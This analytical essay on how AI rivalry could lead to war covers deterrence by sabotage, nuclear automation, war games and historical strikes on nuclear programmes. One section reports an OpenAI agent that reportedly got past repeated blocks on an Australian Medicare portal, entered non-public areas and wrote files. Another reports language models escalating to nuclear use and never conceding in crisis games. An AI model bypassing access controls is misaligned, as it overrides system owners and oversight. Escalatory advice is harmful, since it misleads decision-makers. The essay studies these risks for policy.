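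The United States might restrain its AI projects if China threatened to sabotage them, because most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also offer to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree. But American leaders could dismiss the threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, or they could refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. They might also move the work to protected sites and continue.

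Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out serious sabotage (0.7 × 0.6), made up of a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and about a 17% chance that it refuses. A refusal need not lead to war, but war would be most likely to start after one. The figures leave out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works without China having to carry it out. They also treat the claims as roughly independent, although Delaney accepts that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

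The same figures are a reason to doubt that raising China's concern about superintelligence, which Delaney lists among the policies MAIM's supporters might want, is a good way to make MAIM work. If China became certain of the danger and nothing else changed, the chance that the United States would back down would rise from 25% to 36%, but the chance that China would sabotage and the United States would refuse to back down would also rise, from about 17% to 24%. Raising America's willingness to back down is safer, because it turns refusals into settlements without making the first attack any likelier, unless China takes that willingness as an invitation to attack.

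To judge whether governments should want MAIM, Delaney compares a war that goes nuclear, a long joint slowdown and an unhindered American race. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks control is fairly easy, or who dreads sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, may prefer the race. Delaney thinks both should want better ways to verify an agreement and more research on keeping AI under control.

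### Does announcing the threat make attack thinkable?

Hendrycks announced the paper in a post called *on the rationality of deterring asi*. One reader praised its candour about physical attacks but complained that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if governments would attack a superintelligence project anyway, saying so openly could keep a rival from starting a war by mistake.

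Such threats were being discussed publicly in September 2026, just after Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report called *Superpowers and AGI*. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, Stokes wanted the US government to rehearse when and how it might step in to keep China from reaching AGI first. The options ranged from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes acknowledged that strikes could draw the two countries into full-scale war. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, omitted the milder options.

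William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what they might later be used for, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. According to 蕃新聞, Hu wanted China to retaliate against American bases in Asia, data centres and the American mainland, and to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu said the aim was to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear.

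Stokes's proposal keeps the violent steps of MAIM's escalation ladder but lacks much of what was supposed to make MAIM safe. It aims to stop China from getting ahead, and if China did so anyway, Stokes wanted the United States to be ready to copy or obtain the technology. The report also recommended talks with China, but none of the recommendations that 蕃新聞 lists would limit American AI. The trigger is AGI, a threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja themselves had dismissed as having too little meaning to guide a rival's behaviour.

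Neither the think-tank analyst nor the retired editor speaks for a government, and there is no sign that either government has adopted their ideas. But Chinese planners now have a published reason to bury or disperse their data centres, which would count under MAIM as a step towards confrontation. If Beijing adopted Hu's position, an American strike would become less likely, but a mistaken one would be much more dangerous. A threat to sabotage AI projects is most likely to keep the peace when the government making it stops its own work at the limit it sets for its rival, because otherwise the rival will see the threat as part of a plan to win.

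## The case that ordinary military competition is the greater danger

Some scholars expect AI to affect the risk of war mainly through armed forces that use it in existing disputes, as they once used railways and radar. They doubt that the main factor will be one government's fear of what another's AI project will become, though such fear could start a war through racing, enforced halts or threats of sabotage. The danger from military use already exists and does not depend on superintelligence.

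### Six ways AI could cause a war

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six hypotheses in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). A RAND newsletter summarises them.

| Hypothesis | How it could lead to war |
|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state that AI has strengthened sees new chances for aggression |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before AI makes its rival much stronger |
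| Cheaper aggression | AI reduces losses of people and equipment, so war looks less forbidding |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders pick a fight abroad to deflect anger about economic and social disruption |
| Accidents | An AI system takes a military action that nobody intended |
| Distorted decisions | AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice |

The four researchers concluded that none of these was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures limit mistakes.

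Nuclear deterrence makes deliberate aggression very risky, so it should discourage a leader who is tempted by new strength, cheap weapons or trouble at home. It protects much less against accidents and bad advice, because a leader who misreads events may believe that the other side has already attacked. The main protection against those dangers is human oversight, which AI could weaken. Even an accident that would not directly cause a war could make an existing crisis over Taiwan harder to control.

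### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear-armed state would have much less reason to start a preventive war if it could survive a rival's superintelligence. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that countermeasures could let it survive, and he lists several besides decoys. A state facing better missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the submarines could carry their missiles in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal instead. A general could choose a route by tossing a coin in private, and a computer would lack the information to predict the result.

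Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks an AI with unlimited powers would be a poor reason to race, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. The argument for racing therefore works only if an AI is strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence but limited enough for its owner to use safely.

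North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. Before nuclear weapons, conflict was more like a wrestling match that the stronger side could expect to win. Great economic growth from AI would help a state much less in a conflict between nuclear powers, because how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its strength.

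One weakness of this argument is that countermeasures take years to build, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that much time. Some countermeasures would also be dangerous. If the United States found a Chinese nuclear device hidden in Los Angeles, the discovery could start the war the device was meant to deter. Fearon himself expects efforts to restore a threatened deterrent to bring new risks. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

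A lead in AI would also take time to become military strength. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant design for drone swarms, which would still need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. In *Superpowers and AGI*, the report that raised the option of strikes on Chinese data centres, Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which would sometimes prove unworkable. Stokes also considers how AGI could weaken the state that had it, through loss of control or political turmoil.

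These delays give a rival time to adapt, which makes a desperate attack less likely. They are much shorter for cyberweapons, which need no factories. Stokes also thinks the race towards AGI could raise the risk of military conflict in several ways, so the report gives more reason to doubt sudden dominance than to be complacent about racing.

### When decisions speed up

Armed forces have a strong reason to use AI even if they don't expect AGI, because it helps them act before an opponent can. The American Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other methods to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that it let 20 people match the performance of a targeting operation that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached American commanders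 within minutes.

A country facing such a force has to worry about losing before its leaders have time to think. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how this fear could lead to riskier nuclear policies. A government might decide to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let local commanders fire without further orders. Either policy protects against a sudden defeat but makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

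However, countries already plan for rapid conventional defeat, and AI might also give leaders more time. A system that recognised a missile launch sooner would give them extra minutes to check whether the attack was real. Horowitz therefore doubts that faster warfare must make nuclear war more likely. But each government controls only its own systems, so the other side's faster attacks may cancel out the time it gains from earlier warnings.

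### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. An officer today might find that judgment harder to make. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center points out that Petrov knew how the system worked and how it could fail. It describes a hypothetical official whose AI reports a 94% probability of a launch and who has no way to reconstruct the reasoning behind that figure.

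People sometimes trust a machine over better evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz thinks the risk of this bias is greatest when a technology is new and its users expect too much of it. An AI for recognising nuclear attacks would be especially hard to judge, because its makers would have to train it on simulated attacks.

Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Keeping humans in charge did not prevent the attack.

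Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle such advice. They showed 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, pictures of aircraft and asked them to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

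The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested rather than still in training. Members of the public barely responded to that difference.

This suggests that military education can teach people when to trust a machine, but other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% accuracy in practice against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. They also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Cadets looking at wing shapes in a classroom are also under far less pressure than a general who has been told that missiles are on the way.

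Evidence about senior commanders is even scarcer. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the US Army has tried out generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but that its true effect on human decision-making is unexplored.

### AI models in command of a nuclear crisis

Much of the public alarm about AI and nuclear war comes from games in which AI models play the leaders. The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in command of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

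On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, honestly or not, and privately chose an action. Both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. The opponent could see the action but not that it was unintended.

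The widely quoted 95% figure is the share of games, 20 of the 21, in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels or staging a demonstration, not the share in which anybody used a nuclear weapon. Actual use was less common, though still alarming. Claude escalated at least to tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

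All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Some of Payne's footnotes describe those two cases as the model's own choices, which conflicts with the main text. The models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, including surrender.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. This resembles the logic of preventive war. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

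The results are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. An AI model has no family or city to lose, and real governments have come through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne's instructions also described one superpower's leadership as tolerant of risk. Every game produced a winner, so the models may have treated a nuclear crisis as a contest to win. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave both AI models and national security experts a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the humans, and small changes in the scenario strongly influenced them.

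The games matter more as a warning about AI advisers. An adviser that never recommends a concession can affect a leader's decisions even if the leader keeps command. Newer models may behave differently, and developers could train them to do so, but a defence ministry would need to test the model it planned to use.

### Fear for the survival of nuclear forces

AI could also help a state find its enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, Horowitz writes, while sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. A government that expected to lose its nuclear weapons early in a war would be tempted to use them first.

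An attacker that finds a weapon may still fail to destroy it. A mobile launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and the attacker would have to hit all the launchers at almost the same moment. Tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors and much better batteries. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) lists the contest between hiding and finding among the four that AI may change most. It advises American forces to use more deception, which fits Fearon's view that AI will help those who hide as well as those who search.

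Even so, a government that doubts its nuclear forces can survive an attack may automate launch decisions, as Rendall and colleagues feared. Horowitz expects countries such as North Korea and Pakistan to be more tempted to do this than the United States. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could get around American missile defences. Payne also cites experiments in which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A weak state could therefore see automation as a way to look resolute.

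AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will keep control of nuclear weapons for themselves, and points to China's system, which reserves the highest military decisions for Xi Jinping as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Horowitz agrees that leaders dislike tying their own hands but notes that autocrats also distrust their officers. Automation would leave fewer people who could disobey an order to launch, but also fewer who could recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

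Ordinary military competition and the race for superintelligence can be hard to separate. If China feared that an American AI project would neutralise its deterrent, it could put its missiles on higher alert, which would be much easier and less risky for it than attacking the project. A false alarm might then start a war years later, and the race would be one of the causes even if no AI project was a target.

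### Cheaper ways to use force

Uncrewed weapons let a government attack without risking its own soldiers. In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1. If they have even odds of winning and war would cost each of them 0.1, any deal that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting. If uncrewed weapons halved those costs, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55. No deal would then satisfy both sides if each overestimated its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points, instead of 10.

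Nuclear powers considering war care far more about the possible loss of cities than about the price of drones, so cheap weapons are more likely to cause small clashes than planned great-power wars. But a small clash could escalate. A government that would never have sent pilots into a disputed area may be willing to send drones, and its rival may be equally willing to shoot them down.

In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. That supports the optimists, though Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. The same method might be more frightening to a country with a smaller arsenal.

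Fearon thinks AI will probably favour the defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Governments might also be more cautious if they are unsure whether an enemy has hacked their weapons. But the first state to improve its targeting could have a brief advantage. China might use such an advantage to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

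### If an AI agent broke into the wrong network

A civilian AI system could cause a crisis too. In June 2026 the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal blocked an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues AI failures, records that the agent reportedly got past repeated blocks, entered non-public areas and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

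Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The breach became public only in late September, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

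Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, its investigators would have found that software from a leading American company had got past several barriers and left files behind. Spies do this, and so do hackers preparing for later sabotage. Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe an American denial, because the United States would also deny a real operation.

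Beijing would probably still have concluded that this was spying and limited itself to a protest. Medicine statistics are an odd target for saboteurs, and the two countries already tolerate a lot of hacking. The inference would be much more dangerous if an agent entered an air-defence network during a blockade of Taiwan, because Chinese commanders might think that an American attack was hours away. OpenAI disclosed the breach about three months after it happened. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so an explanation that slow would have come too late to help.

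The breach was a small loss of control over a commercial product. It did not come from military competition, and no government had ordered it. But the danger of such an accident depends on the military situation at the time, including how quickly each side is prepared to shoot.

### Safety measures that leave research alone

Several measures would reduce these risks without slowing the most advanced AI research. The clearest is to require a human decision before any nuclear launch, a principle that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024. However, Horowitz warns that governments that fear for their nuclear forces are the most tempted to automate launch decisions and may refuse to join such an agreement.

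A human who merely approves a machine's recommendations also offers little protection. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* emphasises how people work with military AI, and calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology. Officers need practice with systems that sometimes fail, and independent evidence to check warnings against. Horowitz sees education as one of the best ways to match trust in a system to what it can do.

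Governments could also make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, using the safer countermeasures Fearon describes. This is a competitive step, but it reduces the pressure to strike first or to automate. A Chinese government confident that its missiles would survive an attack would have less reason to launch on a false alarm, though the United States might dislike seeing those missiles become more secure.

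Horowitz proposes an agreement on accidents modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced misunderstandings between the American and Soviet navies. Governments would share information about autonomous systems in the field and tell each other when something went wrong. But they may withhold information for fear of revealing what their systems can do. Extending such an agreement to commercial agents would also require companies to report a breach within hours, so that their government could warn a rival before the rival drew the wrong conclusion.

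In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should agree on ways to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Such a mark might have helped identify the intruder in the Medicare portal as a commercial agent, but it would reassure a rival only if spies could not copy it.

Reporting and labelling help after an agent has broken in. Preventing a break-in may mean testing agents for longer or restricting their internet access, which would slow companies trying to stay ahead of their competitors.

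## Would a government really attack? History, exercises and beliefs

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from succeeding. If no government ever would, races, enforced halts and threats of sabotage are all much less dangerous than their critics fear. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents. American officials and analysts have also begun to rehearse AI crises, and several China specialists have tried to work out what Beijing believes about AGI.

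### When the odds of an attack are highest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for peace if it continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework from RAND's version of the paper. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and writes the newsletter.)

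Leaders have more reason to attack if they expect a large shift in power. AGI could cause such a shift by producing explosive economic growth or giving one side's armed forces a decisive advantage. The speed of the shift also matters, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up if AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies do.

An attack might also fail to stop an AI project. Bombs can destroy chips and power supplies, but the researchers would still know how to build the system, and copies of a trained model might survive elsewhere. The RAND version suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that no single strike could stop a project, which is the opposite of what supporters of MAIM want.

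A government that attacks a nuclear power could suffer enormous harm, but it will worry less about this if it thinks it can keep the fighting small.

The remaining factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without having to fight. Britain doesn't expect conflict with the United States, so it could fall far behind an American AGI project without considering bombing it.

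Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state with AGI to keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

Most surprisingly, after working through three scenarios, they thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *The Manhattan Trap* instead predicts a desperate attack by the state that is losing the race.

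The leader might be the more dangerous of the two, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a state that is behind sees a 60% chance that AGI will be decisive, a 50% chance that an attack would stop the leader's project, and a 50% chance that the leader would otherwise use its power to ruin that state. Attacking then removes a 15% chance of ruin (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), which may not be worth a war. A state that already has AGI knows much better whether it is decisive, and AGI may have given it better weapons for an attack. If it puts the first two chances at 90% and 80% and the third at 50%, attacking removes a 36% chance of ruin (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). It may also have better defences against retaliation. But a state with such a large advantage might be able to stay ahead peacefully.

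If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war would continue after somebody won the race. The winner, probably the United States given its current lead, would have a competitive reason to attack anyone about to catch up.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AGI may be are more likely to attack, but keeping them ignorant seems irresponsible. Clark also suggests that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will change everything. This overstates the role of that belief, which settles only the first of the four variables. A fully convinced leader might still decide that an attack would fail or not be worth the losses.

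### How governments treated nuclear programmes

Like an AGI project, a nuclear programme takes years, threatens to change the balance of power and depends on buildings that an enemy can bomb. Several governments have had to decide whether to bomb another country's nuclear programme.

| Case | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Not until August 1949 | The United States did not attack |
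| United States and China, 1963–1964 | Not until October 1964 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a small arsenal | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs | The United States planned for a strike, then made a deal |
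| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites |

The early Cold War is the best test of the claim that a state will fight to preserve a monopoly. Some American officers and politicians wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but President Truman rejected the idea. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence analysts also overestimated how much time was left. In the summer of 1949, they estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

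American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and left a detailed record of why they held back. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not soon change the balance of power, because the United States would remain so much stronger. It also warned that an attack might miss unknown sites, and that China could rebuild within a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let the Chinese test go ahead than attack unprovoked.

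Most of Burdette and Demelash's variables were present in that decision. American officials expected only a small shift in power and doubted that bombing would work for long. Conflict with China also turned out not to be inevitable, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

By 1969 China had a small number of nuclear weapons, and in March of that year it had fought the Soviet Union over their border. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never carried out the strike, and the two countries began talks that autumn. American disapproval and China's large army may have mattered as much as its few bombs, but the case suggests that even a small arsenal can make an attacker hesitate.

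In every case in the table where a government attacked, the target had no nuclear weapons. The exceptions outside the table happened during wars already under way, as when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and Ukraine attacked Russian bombers in 2025. No government has started a war with a nuclear power by bombing its nuclear programme.

This is encouraging because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but the record is short. Suppose there had been five serious opportunities to attack a nuclear-armed state's programme, each with a 20% chance of leading to an attack. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no attacks.

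### What the attacks achieved

Israel's bombing of Osirak destroyed the reactor, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not retaliate. But Iraq then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found that it was much larger than foreign governments had realised. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi nuclear weapon or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

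A government whose data centres had been bombed would have similar reasons to rebuild underground. It might also resume work much faster than Iraq did if it had kept copies of its models and could buy more chips.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders, and the United States joined in, striking three sites. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving a warning, and a ceasefire followed within days. This seems to support the idea that a limited strike can stay limited, but the United States and Iran were at war again less than a year later, and Iran was a far weaker opponent than China would be.

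Covert sabotage has led to less escalation. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and no war followed. If Washington or Beijing ever attacks an AI project, covert sabotage seems far more likely than an air strike.

The worst precedent is Iraq in 2003, when the United States invaded a country over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and that mistake made them more willing to assume the worst in 2003. AI progress is harder to observe than uranium enrichment, so a government that had just been surprised by a rival's model might likewise overestimate the rival's progress.

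### Attacks on enemies, pressure on friends

A government may attack a nuclear programme out of rivalry, because it fears what a particular enemy would do with the bomb, or for nonproliferation, because it wants fewer states to have the bomb at all. Nonproliferation is the closer parallel to a safety-driven attack on an AI project.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear programmes. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, or if the target was highly autocratic. These findings suggest that states are motivated much more by fear of a particular enemy than by a general dislike of proliferation.

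The United States did oppose nuclear programmes in friendly countries. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop theirs. Both depended on American protection, so it did not need to bomb them. It justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as nonproliferation, but it had treated Iran as an enemy since 1979.

Governments that have used force to stop a dangerous technology have used it against enemies. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that says it is attacking for safety will probably also have a competitive motive, and the target will notice. Destroying a data centre in a trusted, friendly country, as Yudkowsky argues for, has no real precedent.

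The parallel is limited, though, because governments have never faced a weapon that was likely to escape everyone's control. Most governments thought a British bomb was less dangerous than an Iraqi one because the danger depended so much on who held it. If advanced AI were likely to escape control, it would be nearly as dangerous in Britain as in Iraq. Governments' past behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what they would do if they truly believed this about AI.

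### Data centres as targets in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Before then, it was mostly strategists and science fiction writers who had suggested that a state might bomb an American company's data centre.

The strikes showed that a government at war would consider commercial data centres worth attacking, even in countries other than its main enemy. They also showed that data centres are hard to defend, because they are large, immobile and dependent on power and cooling that a single hit can interrupt.

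Iran's strikes on cloud centres in the Gulf are weak evidence about preventive attacks. American forces were already bombing Iran, so it was not choosing between peace and war. There is no sign that Iran hoped to stop an American AGI project, and the loss of a few cloud centres would not have stopped one. We also cannot infer from the strikes how the United States would respond to such an attack in peacetime.

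Where American companies build data centres affects China's options for attacking them. Delaney argued that if China fired a missile at the American mainland, Washington would not know that it was non-nuclear. An attack on a data centre in the Gulf would not be an attack on American soil. If American companies trained their most advanced models there, China would gain an option for a limited physical attack that it now lacks, although it would also be attacking the host country. Moving the most important training to the United States would put it under the protection of the American nuclear deterrent.

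### When American players faced an AI crisis

History can't show how officials would respond to a danger none of them has faced. RAND has therefore run a series of two-hour exercises called *Day After AGI*, in which players act as the president's most senior national security advisers during a crisis. Each crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. By then the agents are spreading through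 the world's networks and taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a strong response, including moves to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks.

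They could not do all of these at once, because a government that is rushing forces towards Taiwan will find it very hard to ask Beijing for access to Chinese networks. Uncertainty also made the players more aggressive when they feared further attacks. An accident could therefore start a confrontation with China in the week when the two countries most needed to work together.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. In all four runs they said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

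The exercise has weaknesses as a forecast. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in a single run. Nobody played the Chinese government, which in a real crisis would be issuing denials, offering evidence or moving its own forces. RAND recorded the players' arguments but did not count how often they would have retaliated. The scenario also assumes a deadly, global and anonymous attack, so the exercise tests the effects of confusion but doesn't measure how likely that confusion is.

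Shashank Joshi, an editor at *The Economist*, doubts that confusion would lead to war. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes his view that the United States is unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state cyberattack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks usually stays limited. Another person well known in AI policy said that officials would not jump to conclusions if the power grid failed. Nonzero objects that both people assume the president would weigh evidence carefully.

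Joshi is probably right about ordinary cyberattacks, which states have absorbed for decades without going to war. But in the RAND scenario, people die, the attacks continue, and a president would be under great pressure to act before investigators had finished.

### Fear of China and fear of AI led to different advice

A second RAND scenario, "Two Moonshots", bears more directly on motives. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran it six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, American spies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for support.

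Players responded differently to the same intelligence. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players' beliefs about what the first state to reach AGI would gain also affected how seriously they considered steps that could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures usually stop a government from acting on bad intelligence.

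This is some of the best evidence available on whether the desire to win or the desire for safety is more dangerous, and it suggests that the desire to win is. However, it comes from conversations among Americans, and the safety-minded players had an easier choice than they might in real life, because China had not yet refused or broken an agreement in "Two Moonshots". MIRI's treaty allows force only in those situations.

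Players also argued about whether the technical claims were true. The intelligence reports described only a Chinese plan and its deadline, and the American company had a financial interest in saying it had reached AGI. An ambitious Chinese plan could therefore alarm Washington long before any Chinese laboratory had achieved much, just as an ambitious American project might alarm Beijing.

### A model of sabotage and the few forecasts

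*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine the same rivalry. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each government gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each government does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with 1 instead of 3.

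If two governments face the same choice every year, and each would answer sabotage with sabotage from then on, restraint can be the better choice. A government that sabotages gains an extra 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile as long as each government thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance, each year, that the contest will continue for another. A government that expects AGI to settle everything within months doesn't expect those later losses, so it lacks this reason for restraint. This is another way in which belief in a finish line could make conflict more likely.

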